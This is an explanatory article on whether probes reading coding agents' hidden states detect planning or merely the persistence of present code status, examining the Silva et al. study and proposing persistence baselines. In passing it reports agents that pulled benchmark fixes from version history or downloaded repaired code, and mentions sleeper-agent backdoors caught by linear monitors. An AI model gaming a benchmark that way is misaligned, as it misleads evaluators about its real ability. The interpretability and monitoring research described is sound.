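# Do probes that predict a language model's future outcomes detect planning, or the persistence of its present estimate?

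## What does it mean to read a model's future from its internal state?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. The network turns the text into long lists of numbers, and since about 2015 researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover information from those numbers, such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a sentence. Some probes now target things that have not happened yet. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) trained probes on models that repair software and predicted, better than chance, whether the code would pass its tests up to about 25 steps later. The models may be planning ahead, but a model that only registers how the code stands now could give the same kind of result, provided that failing code usually keeps failing for a while.

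### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run only has to predict the next token, so if the model prepares for later tokens, it learned to do so in training.

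Between the text and the scores lie a few dozen layers. At every position in the text, each layer takes in a vector, adds something to it and passes it on. That vector is the hidden state, and in the two models that Silva and colleagues studied it has 2,048 numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, give the update that each layer makes. In words:

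*new state = old state + attention output + MLP output*

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network, then transforms the information at each position separately. The hidden state is a running total that every layer adds to, so it is also called the "residual stream".

After the last layer, the model computes scores for the next token from a single vector, the state at the final position, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains. Through attention, that vector can depend on every token before it. It also holds more information than predicting the next token requires. *What do your logits know?* (2026) draws on earlier probing work to describe the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output.

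Text that does not exist yet cannot affect a model's current computation, so a successful forecast means that something in the model's present state correlates with the later outcome. The dispute is about whether that something is a plan or a present estimate that persists.

### Training a probe on an agent's runs

An agent is a language model with access to tools. A coding agent writes a command, such as one to open a file, edit it or run the tests. Software executes the command and appends the output to the text, and the model writes its next command. Each such round is a step, and a run is one complete attempt at a task. The median run in the coding-agent study lasted 52 steps. The same agent can succeed in some runs of a task and fail in others, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

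A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* the weights, *b* the constant and σ the squeezing function. To train the probe, researchers save hidden states from many runs and label each one, for instance 1 if the code fails its tests and 0 if it passes. They then adjust the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model. A future-outcome probe is trained the same way, except that the state from step *t* gets the label that holds at step *t* + *k*, where *k* is the horizon.

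A probe with 2,048 weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, so it should be scored on examples outside that data. If an agent's attempts at the same bug were split between the training and test sets, the probe could identify the bug and predict its usual outcome. Silva and colleagues therefore divided the data by task, keeping all runs of a task in the same set.

### What an AUC measures

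Most results in this field are reported as an AUC ("area under the curve"). Suppose a probe scores five runs at step 10 on how likely each one's code is to fail at step 30.

| Run | Probe's score | Tests at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | fail |
| B | 0.6 | fail |
| C | 0.5 | pass |
| D | 0.4 | fail |
| E | 0.2 | pass |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run scores above a randomly chosen passing one. Three failing runs and two passing runs make six pairs. Runs A and B each outscore both passing runs, which gives four correct pairs. Run D outscores E but not C, which gives a fifth. Five of the six pairs are correct, so the AUC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

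AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten would leave the AUC at 0.83, even though run A's predicted chance of failure would fall to 9 per cent. AUC is more informative than plain accuracy when one outcome is common. If nine runs in ten fail, a rule that always predicts "fail" is right 90 per cent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

### Could the probe be fitting noise?

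A high AUC could still come partly from the probe's flexibility or from a fault in the procedure. The usual check is to shuffle the labels among the hidden states and train the probe again. Shuffling breaks every link between state and label, so the new probe should score about 0.5. If it scores clearly higher, it is fitting noise, or test data has leaked into the training set. In the coding-agent study, the AUC of the shuffled-label probes fell to 0.50.

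Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the subtler problem that a probe might learn the task itself and use the hidden state only to identify the word. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 tags, using ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it occurs, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. No language model can have learned these tags beforehand, but a probe can memorise them and apply them to new sentences. It could not do this if the labels were randomised separately for each example.

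Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point, but it made the probe so good at memorising arbitrary tags that its success on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a large part of why researchers prefer linear probes.

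*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the reasoning than with late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. An ordinary shuffle would not expose a probe that relied on position alone, because it also removes the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the same-position control. The AUC was higher by 0.284 on average for the Llama model that the paper tested, which has 8 billion parameters, and by 0.263 for the slightly smaller Qwen model.

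Probes of agents raise the same difficulty. Shuffled labels and control tasks can rule out that a probe is fitting noise or memorising, but they cannot show which real regularity it detects.

### Four explanations of one correct forecast

Suppose an agent's code fails its tests at step 10 of a run, and a probe on the hidden state at that step correctly predicts that the code will still fail at step 30. What did the probe detect?

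A probe that predicts from a model's hidden state that its code will be failing twenty steps later may only be detecting that the code is failing now. The hidden state may encode that estimate because the context already contains the test output, or enough of the patch to show that something is missing. If failing code mostly stays failing over twenty steps, the present estimate will usually match the later outcome. How well a probe can score through this persistence depends on how often the predicted property changes.

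The probe may instead be detecting that a task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bugs from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and scores every attempt at a bug with that bug's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of one failure and one success, it ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same bug, so its AUC is 0.90. Within either bug, its AUC is 0.5. A difficulty signal like this can still be predictive when training and test data are split by task, because the traits that make one bug hard may make unseen bugs hard as well.

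The model may also have judged its own work. An agent that doubts a patch it has written might represent that doubt in its hidden states, and if its doubts are reliable, the patches it doubts will fail more often. This self-judgement can be wrong, and in those cases it differs from an estimate of the facts. If the agent is confident in a broken patch, a probe that relies on that confidence will predict success, regardless of what the tests would show.

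The result would be exciting if it were explained by lookahead, meaning that the model at step 10 represents specific later actions or states and uses them to choose what to do now. For example, it might already represent that it will spend the next twenty steps on a different file, which leaves the faulty function untouched. Runs that keep failing are a poor place to look for lookahead, because agents presumably seldom plan to fail. A run that fails at step 10 and passes at step 30 is better evidence if the probe predicted the change, although an easy task could also explain a correct prediction.

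All four readings can be true of the same hidden state. A hard task tends to produce failing code, and it may well also produce doubt about the code and plans that lead nowhere. A linear probe adds up whatever signals help it predict the outcome, so evidence for one reading does not refute the others. The useful question is how much of the probe's score remains after accounting for persistence, difficulty and self-judgement.

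### Decodable, computed, used

The word "planning" combines three separate claims. Information about the outcome may be *decodable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the hidden state. The model may have *computed* it by considering later steps. And the model may *use* it, so that its behaviour would change if the information did. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions, between content about the future, the processing that builds such content, and its influence on the choice. Some of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a model could easily use its estimate that the code is failing now, by going back to edit it, without computing anything about step 30.

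*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) states that decodability "is a property of a reader". *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, gives the example of training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's images, from which nobody concludes that the camera learned to recognise objects.

Sion's own experiments show how a probe can mislead about a model's computation. They test whether a model that picks one path in a small rule-based world also encodes a path it did not pick in its hidden states. In one design, knowing the chosen path could be enough to work out the other by elimination, so a probe could succeed even if the model had never represented the unchosen path. Sion then matched pairs of worlds to prevent this. Accuracy was 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.18).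 Sion concludes only that this method failed to detect the representations, not that they are absent. Even a real forecast inside a model need not come from considering later steps, because the model could have learned in training that similar situations tend to end badly.

A model uses information in its internal state only if that information affects what the model does, and a successful probe doesn't establish this. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where some property was the same in every example, and so was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' internal states. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a more direct case. A probe on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, recovers the correct belief about the condition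 of a simple random process, yet replacing the full hidden state fails to steer the model's output. Similar replacements did steer the output in the paper's main experiments, so the method can work. The model may route the information through some other place, but the probe results alone did not show that the two cases differed. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about cause, which should then be tested by altering the hidden state.

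### What depends on the answer

Decodability can be enough for someone who monitors agents, because a detector can raise an alarm without an explanation of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the text switches on. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, though its makers built it without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

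The usefulness of a monitor that forecasts failure depends on the signal it uses. If that signal is the persistence of the model's present estimate, the monitor will miss runs that look fine now and go wrong later, where a warning would be most useful. If the signal is task difficulty, the forecast can help decide which tasks should get more computing time, but, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues stress, it gives no grounds for stopping one attempt at a task and letting another continue. If the signal is the agent's judgement of its own work, the monitor fails when the agent is confidently wrong.

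The distinction also bears on whether language models have intentional agency, one of the properties that AI welfare researchers examine. Sion notes that a capacity to represent the outcomes of possible actions may support means-end reasoning and, on some accounts, contribute to such agency, but that it would not be enough to establish agency and would not be evidence of consciousness. If the persistence of a model's present estimate explains a probe's forecast, the forecast does not show that the model has this capacity.

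## What did the study of coding agents measure and claim?

In a study that appeared in July 2026, Silva and colleagues first tested whether a probe can identify the current status of the code from a model's hidden state. They then trained probes to predict the code's status up to 50 steps later, and the figure of about 25 steps comes from this second experiment. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on the set-up, particularly on how the study labels a program between edits and which runs continue long enough to be labelled 50 steps later.

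### Two agents and 22,714 runs

Reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, so Silva and colleagues used two downloadable models, Poolside's Laguna-XS.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Poolside's *Laguna M.1 XS.2 technical report* lists Laguna at 33 billion parameters and Qwen at 35 billion, with about 3 billion active at a time in each. The two models are nearly the same size, although Silva and colleagues describe their Qwen results as a replication at larger scale.

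Each model used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). SWE-bench, the project behind one of the two sets of tasks, describes it as a simple loop that gives the model a command line and a problem. The researchers limited each run to 100 steps and each command to three minutes.

The first set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real Python projects. Human annotators checked that the descriptions are clear and the tests correct. The second, SWE-Bench Pro, is harder. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines, whereas the reference solutions in Pro average 107 lines across about four files. Pro's public part has 731 tasks from projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

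Silva and colleagues collected 22,714 runs. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits to the code, because agents spend most of their steps on other things, such as reading files and running commands. On Verified, each model attempted every task ten times. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues later analysed those runs and found that Laguna had both successes and failures on 41 per cent of the tasks and Qwen on 35 per cent. On the other tasks, all ten of a model's attempts had the same outcome.

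### Four properties of a program

The probes target four yes-or-no properties of the code:

- *Well-formedness*: the code parses, meaning that it obeys the grammar of its programming language.
- *Full correctness*: the code passes the task's test suite.
- *Partial correctness*: the code reduces the number of failing tests.
- *Regression*: the code breaks something that worked before.

The benchmark supplies two kinds of tests. Some fail on the original program and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. The others pass on the original program and should keep passing. Suppose a task has three tests of the first kind and 200 of the second, and an edit makes two of the three pass but breaks one of the 200. The edited code is well-formed, and it is partially correct because two tests now fail instead of three. It is also a regression and isn't fully correct.

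"Correct" here means only that the code passes these tests, which is a real limitation for Pro. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks, an automated pipeline judged 200 of them broken and software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so working solutions fail. Others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Tasks with impossible demands matter for a forecasting study because their code will fail at every step of every run, whatever the agent does or plans.

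### How a label extends between edits

The program changes only when the agent edits it, so the study sets the four labels at each edit and applies them to every hidden state until the next edit. Hidden states before the first edit get the labels of the unmodified program. That program still has the bug, so it counts as failing for full correctness, and no edit has repaired or broken anything yet.

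In a hypothetical run of the median length, 52 steps, the agent makes edits at steps 20 and 35, and only the second edit fixes the bug.

| Steps | Program at that time | Full correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | unmodified | fail |
| 20–34 | after the first edit | fail |
| 35–52 | after the second edit | pass |

With a horizon of ten, a probe that reads the state at step 15 has to predict the label at step 25, which is the outcome of the first edit. The agent has not yet made that edit at step 15. At step 22, the probe has to predict the label at step 32, but the agent has already made the edit that determines it. Silva and colleagues describe their horizon probes as predicting the outcome of future edits, but this is true of only some pairs of steps, because each label carries forward until the next edit. In this run, 42 steps have another step ten later. An edit falls between the two steps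 in 20 of these pairs, and the label changes in only ten. A probe that always predicted the present label would be right on the other 32.

Holding the labels also means that many hidden states share each label, so the dataset has far fewer separate outcomes than states. The median run is about 36,000 tokens long, and the researchers recorded a state at every fifth token, or about 7,200 states per layer. If the run has two edits, those states correspond to only three versions of one program.

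### What the probes recovered about the present

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each property, model, benchmark and layer. They report results for five of the models' 40 layers: 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40. These are the AUCs at the best of those five layers.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.571 | 0.779 | 0.587 | 0.737 |
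| Full correctness | 0.727 | 0.732 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Partial correctness | 0.708 | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.841 |
| Regression | 0.678 | 0.745 | 0.721 | 0.792 |

Full and partial correctness are roughly 0.10 easier to decode from Qwen than from Laguna. The gap for regression is about half that.

How well a probe predicts also depends on the layer it reads. For full correctness in Qwen on Pro, the AUC is 0.664 at layer 1, peaks at 0.832 at layer 31 and falls to 0.777 at layer 40. Laguna shows the same rise and fall, with its peak at layer 21. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had to compute whether a patch is right, because that depends on the patch, the surrounding code and the bug description together, and layer 1 has barely begun to combine information from different parts of the text. Well-formedness on Pro is the exception. A probe on layer 1 predicts it almost as well as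 a probe on any later layer, which suggests that the probe may be detecting something much simpler, such as the kind of task.

A probe might reach 0.83 partly by using information about the agent's edits and test results. The unmodified program always fails, so a probe can get some pairs right just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, and the text of the run contains that information. Test results the agent has already seen would also help. Using this information wouldn't make the result wrong, because a model that tracks its own edits and test results does represent something about its program, but it would be much less impressive than judging the code itself.

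A better argument that the probes found something general is that they transfer between benchmarks. Silva and colleagues applied probes trained on one benchmark to runs from the other, without retraining. For full correctness, the Qwen probe trained on Verified scored 0.767 on Pro, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on Pro itself. The corresponding figures for Laguna are 0.645 and 0.732. Across both models and both directions, the probes for full and partial correctness lost between 0.04 and 0.09. A probe that had only memorised features of particular Python projects should have lost much more, but one that detects hard tasks might well transfer too.

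The well-formedness probes did not transfer between benchmarks. None reached 0.57 on the benchmark it wasn't trained on, even though the Laguna probe scores 0.779 when trained and tested on Pro. The researchers attribute this to differences between the benchmarks, since almost all the code on Verified parses, while Pro has several languages and more varied syntax errors.

### Predicting the code up to 50 steps later

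For the second half of the study, the researchers trained the probes on later labels and varied the horizon *k* from 0 to 50 steps. They discuss mainly the results for Laguna, where the best-layer AUCs for full correctness are approximately these:

| Horizon | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 steps | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. The curves for partial correctness and for Qwen have the same shape.

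The values at horizon 0 differ from those in the earlier table, where Laguna scores 0.727 and 0.732 on what should be the same task, because the test data are different. A state can have a label 50 steps later only if the run continues that long, so the researchers dropped all states from the last 50 steps of every run. They did this for the whole curve, so each horizon is scored on the same states. Otherwise, a fall in the AUC between two horizons could simply reflect a different mix of runs.

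Only 40 to 60 per cent of the runs are long enough to contribute to the curve. A run of the median length contributes its first two steps, and even a run that reaches the cap of 100 steps contributes only its first 50. The curve therefore describes the early part of long runs, when many agents may not have edited anything yet. If so, detecting whether an agent has started to edit would be especially useful there, which may partly explain why the scores at horizon 0 are higher. Long runs are also an unusual sample because failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, according to earlier research that Silva and colleagues cite.

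To check whether this filter produces the shape of the curve, the researchers repeated the analysis with a maximum horizon of 15, which keeps 90 to 99 per cent of the runs. The AUC again rises as the horizon shrinks to zero, and the layers rank in the same order. This is decent evidence that the steep part of the curve is real, but the check doesn't cover the bend near 25 steps or the flat stretch after it.

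### Where "25 steps" comes from

The paper's abstract says that the probes perform "above chance up to roughly 25 steps in advance", but they remain above chance beyond that point. At 50 steps the AUC is still about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro, and the researchers say that an edit's outcome remains weakly predictable at that distance. The 25-step figure marks where the AUC stops falling steeply. The researchers also note that the AUC stays above 0.5 for at least 25 steps in almost every layer, so 25 is roughly a lower bound on how far ahead the probes beat chance.

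The share of the signal left at 25 steps depends on the benchmark. On Verified, the AUC falls from 0.27 above chance to 0.05 above it, so about a fifth of the advantage remains. On Pro, it falls from 0.32 above chance to 0.15, so nearly half remains, and almost a third remains at 50 steps. If "horizon" means the distance at which prediction fails, the Pro curve doesn't show one. If it means the distance at which prediction has become much worse, the horizon is shorter on Verified, which has the easier tasks, and that would be slightly strange for a planning horizon. A long flat stretch above chance is easier to explain if part of the signal is something that stays constant during a run, such as task difficulty.

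The curves have one reference line, at 0.50, for random guessing. Silva and colleagues do not compare their horizon probes with a persistence baseline, although their data allowed it, since every hidden state had both a present and a future label. The results therefore establish that the hidden states predict later correctness better than chance, but not that they predict it better than the present condition of the code does.

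A probe could also predict an agent's success because the agent has already seen the fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents agents that exploited ordinary command-line access, which let them find the finished fix in the project's version history or download the repaired code. CAIS names mini-SWE-agent among the scaffolds that allow this unless someone blocks it. If any of the 22,714 runs went this way, the successful edit was in the model's context before the agent made it.

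### What the researchers concluded

Silva and colleagues conclude that a coding agent's hidden states encode properties of programs it has not written yet. They call the distance over which this holds the "latent programming horizon" and present their result as the first evidence of a long-term horizon in coding agents. On the evidence they give, the prediction itself is solid, since it appears in two models and on two benchmarks.

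They are also fairly careful not to claim that the agent uses this information when it acts. Under the heading "Decodability is not causality", they say that their probes do not establish this, and they leave the test to future work. The test would be to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and measure the effect on the next edit. They say less about how the model arrives at the information. They write that these representations "run ahead of the agent's own edits". This wording suggests that the model has computed something about the edits to come, which persistence would not require.

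The precedents that Silva and colleagues cite also suggest planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a probe predicts the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Silva and colleagues cite another network, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, as encoding its planned actions up to roughly 50 steps ahead. They call these results demonstrations of learned horizons and say that their own work shows the same for coding agents.

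The comparison is weaker than it seems because the probes predict very different things. The chess probe predicts a particular move. The main probe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) predicts the directions in which boxes will move from the squares of the grid, and the paper says that even this omits some details of a complete plan, such as the order in which to move the boxes. A coding probe predicts only pass or fail, not which file the agent will edit next or what it will change there. Many different futures end in "fail", so a correct prediction is little evidence that the model represents any one of them. The chess study also has causal evidence from experiments that tested which internal activity the network's output depends on.

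Silva and colleagues also cite work closer to their own. Several studies found that hidden states in the middle of a model's written reasoning predict whether its final answer will be right, and one predicted this from the question alone, before the model had produced any answer. These studies are better precedents for predicting a pass or a fail but worse ones for detecting planning, since a question's difficulty can be apparent before anyone has planned how to answer it.

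Silva and colleagues give two further limits. The first is that they tested only two models, with one scaffold and two benchmarks. They expect the same result in the most capable models and under other scaffolds, but say this has yet to be demonstrated. The second is label imbalance. Today's models nearly always write code that parses, so the well-formedness probes had few negative examples to learn from. They say this is why well-formedness consistently has the lowest AUC, although in their results for Laguna on Pro it has the highest of the four.

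They add that the most interesting properties to predict are the ones that "often flip" and take the longest to achieve. Full correctness meets both criteria better than well-formedness does. But the label can change only when the agent makes an edit, and half of the runs have at most two edits.

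## How well does a stable present predict the future?

Someone who knows nothing about the atmosphere can forecast the weather fairly well by predicting that tomorrow will be like today. Meteorologists call this a persistence forecast. They often compare other methods against it, especially over very short periods, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry on the term. The status of an agent's code is similarly stable between edits. Before crediting a probe with detecting plans, one should therefore work out how well it would score by detecting only the present.

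### Skill depends on the reference

Forecasters measure "skill", which is accuracy relative to some simpler method. The Glossary of Meteorology gives a general formula:

*skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)*

A forecast's skill can be measured against random chance, climatology (the long-run average for the place) or persistence. In a hypothetical town, it rains on 30 per cent of days, and rain follows 65 per cent of rainy days but only 15 per cent of dry ones. A forecast of "always dry" is right 70 per cent of the time, and a persistence forecast 79 per cent. If the local weather service is right 85 per cent of the time, its skill is 0.70 against a coin toss, 0.50 against "always dry" and 0.29 against persistence.

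An AUC of 0.5, or chance, is the right baseline for testing whether a probe detects anything at all, but it is too low for testing whether the probe detects anything about the future beyond the present. If labels rarely change, a probe that reads only the present can score almost as well 25 steps ahead as at zero.

*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* explains that meteorologists generally agree a forecast should be compared with the most accurate naive method. A weighted combination of climatology (the long-term average) and persistence (the assumption that present conditions will continue) is more accurate than either alone. For a coding agent, the counterpart of climatology is how often the agent solves that task, so a demanding reference would combine that rate with the present state of the code.

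Some machine-learning research already uses persistence as a baseline. *PonderPounce-WM* (2026), a study of robot control, trains probes to predict how much a quantity will change over the next half second, one second and two seconds, and compares them with a persistence forecast, which assumes no change. The probes explain about 39, 52 and 59 per cent, respectively, of the variance that the persistence forecast leaves unexplained. The robot model has internal slots trained for those horizons, so it is less surprising that they contain forecasts.

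### Why shuffled labels do not test for persistence

The shuffled-label check is good evidence that the probes Silva and colleagues trained weren't fitting noise, but a probe that relied entirely on persistence would pass it too. Shuffling the future labels breaks their link to the present labels as well as to the hidden states.

Researchers who study attention faced this problem with data on people's ability to spot faint targets. Many studies had reported that attention switches rhythmically between objects several times a second, because the rhythms in their data were stronger than those in copies shuffled in time. Brookshire (2022, *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*) pointed out that this comparison tests only whether the data have any structure in time. In simulations where accuracy drifted as a random walk, with no rhythm, two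 published shuffling methods found significant rhythms in 46 and 84 per cent of experiments, when the rate should have been 5 per cent. A method that compared the data with artificial series that drift in a similar way found them in 4.4 per cent. When Brookshire applied better methods to published datasets, they found no evidence of rhythms.

A closer parallel comes from neuroscience, where many studies had concluded that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values of possible actions. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that even weak correlations over time in the recordings can make unrelated neurons appear to represent these values. One remedy, used in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, is to rotate the whole sequence of labels by some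 number of positions instead of shuffling it. Rotation keeps the slow drift in the labels and breaks only their alignment with the recordings.

Rotation wouldn't be enough for the horizon question, because it would also misalign the present labels. A better control would shuffle the future labels only among hidden states with the same present label. Failing code would then turn into passing code exactly as often as in the real data, but the failing states that do so would be chosen at random. A probe trained on these shuffled labels would score what persistence alone yields, and a probe trained on the real labels would have to score higher to show that it detects more than persistence.

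### How much prediction does persistence yield?

The score that persistence yields also has a simple formula. Call a label positive if the code passes its tests, and define two probabilities for a horizon of *k* steps:

- *a* is the chance that the code passes now, given that it will pass *k* steps later.
- *b* is the chance that the code passes now, given that it will fail *k* steps later.

The formula assumes that the probe's score is conditionally independent of the future label given the present one. This means that among states whose code fails now, the scores have the same distribution whether or not the code will later pass, and the same holds among states whose code passes now.

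AUC(*k*) is the probability that the probe scores a random state whose code will pass higher than a random state whose code will fail. These pairs fall into three cases, depending on the states' present labels.

| Present labels of the pair | Chance of this case | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The first passes, the second fails | *a*(1 − *b*) | AUC(0) |
| The first fails, the second passes | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1 − AUC(0) |
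| Both are the same | the remainder | 0.5 |

Pairs with the same present label contribute nothing above chance. The first case contributes *a*(1 − *b*) times the probe's present advantage, AUC(0) − 0.5, and the second subtracts (1 − *a*)*b* times the same amount. Since *a*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*)*b* is just *a* − *b*, the result is:

*AUC(k) − 0.5 = (AUC(0) − 0.5)(a − b)*

For example, if AUC(0) is 0.9, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3, the probe's advantage over chance halves from 0.4 to 0.2, so AUC(*k*) is 0.7.

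Forecasters call the second factor, *a* − *b*, the "true skill statistic" of a persistence forecast. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Forecast Verification Glossary* defines this statistic for yes-or-no forecasts with a formula equivalent to the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which are *a* and *b* for a persistence forecast. The probe's advantage over chance at horizon *k* is therefore its advantage over chance in predicting the present label, multiplied by the skill of persistence. A perfect predictor of the present label has an AUC(0) of 1, so the persistence baseline is 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

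Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the same formula for datasets in which some labels are wrong. They also showed that the ranking with the best AUC on the corrupted labels also has the best AUC on the clean ones. Here, the future label is the corrupted copy of the present one. If the whole hidden state satisfies the independence assumption, the best probe for 25 steps ahead therefore ranks states just as the best probe for the present does. Silva and colleagues trained a new probe for every horizon, but under this assumption there is no separate forward-looking signal for those probes to find.

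The assumption is surely false to some degree. A patch with one wrong character and a patch in the wrong file both count as failing, but the first is more likely to pass soon. A probe that detects how close the code is to correct could therefore beat the formula without detecting any plan. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan) studies the case where the chance of a wrong label varies from example to example. It proves that, for a broad class of such noise, AUC on the noisy labels remains a sound guide to AUC on the clean ones. However, a single *a* and *b* no longer describe every example.

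### The coding-agent curves

Laguna's probe for full correctness on Pro has an advantage over chance of 0.32 at horizon 0 and 0.15 at 25 steps. Persistence explains this drop if *a* − *b* is about 0.47.

We can check whether that number is reasonable by assuming that the label flips with the same chance *p* at every step, in either direction, and that half of the states are positive. After one step, *a* is 1 − *p* and *b* is *p*, so *a* − *b* is 1 − 2*p*. Each further step multiplies the difference by the same factor, so after *k* steps *a* − *b* = (1 − 2*p*)^*k*. A difference of 0.47 at 25 steps corresponds to a flip chance of about 1.5 per cent per step. We can then use the same flip chance to make a prediction for 50 steps and compare it with the observed score.

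| | Pro | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Observed AUC at 0 steps | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Observed AUC at 25 steps | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Required *a* − *b* at 25 steps | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Flip chance per step | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Predicted AUC at 50 steps | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Observed AUC at 50 steps | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The predictions are close to the observed values, though slightly low on both benchmarks. The observed values are all approximate, so the difference on Verified is too small to mean much.

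The flip chance was chosen to fit the score at 25 steps, so the calculation shows only that persistence could produce curves like these. The real *a* and *b* might be quite different. Anyone can compute them without running a model or training a probe, by counting how often the code passes at one step and at a later one in the runs that Silva and colleagues released.

If *a* − *b* is 0.47 on Pro, the persistence baseline at 25 steps is 0.73, above the probe's 0.65. The probe's skill would be 0.30 against chance and about −0.3 against persistence. On Verified, the baseline would be 0.59, compared with the probe's 0.55. Running the tests now and carrying the result forward would then predict better than the probe on both benchmarks. If the count instead gave an *a* − *b* close to zero, persistence of the label could not explain the results at all.

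A rough count of edits suggests that symmetric flips are plausible on Pro but less so on Verified. Laguna averaged 5.3 edits per run on Pro, where its median run had 56 steps. A 1.5 per cent chance of a flip at each step gives 0.8 flips in such a run, so about one edit in six would have to change the label. On Verified, it averaged only 2.9 edits per run, with a median of 55 steps, and a 3.3 per cent chance gives 1.8 flips. Three edits in five would then have to change the label, which seems like a lot for an agent that typically fixes a bug once and moves on. The runs in the horizon curves are longer than average and may contain more edits, but symmetric flips are probably the wrong assumption.

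A more natural picture is one-way repair, in which code starts out failing, then passes and keeps passing, so *b* is zero. Of the states whose code will pass later, *a* is the fraction whose code passes already. If 15 per cent of states on Pro have passing code now, 32 per cent have it 25 steps later and 48 per cent have it 50 steps later, then *a* is 0.47 and 0.31, and the formula gives the observed AUCs of 0.65 and 0.60. On Verified, 5, 27 and 68 per cent would also match the observed AUCs, although the 68 would drop to 45 if the AUC at 50 steps were 0.53 instead of 0.52. These percentages are invented to fit, but they show that quite different histories of the code can produce the same curve, so someone needs to count how many states have passing code at each point.

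### Before the first edit and beyond 25 steps

Before an agent's first edit, every state has the label "fail", so the chance that the code passes now is zero whatever happens later. This makes *a* and *b* both zero, and label persistence gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. If a probe can predict at that stage which runs will end with passing code, its signal must come from something other than label persistence, such as the difficulty of the task or a plan for the fix.

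The horizon curves combine states from before and after the first edit. Reporting the two groups separately would show how much of the score comes from states where label persistence cannot help the probe predict the outcome.

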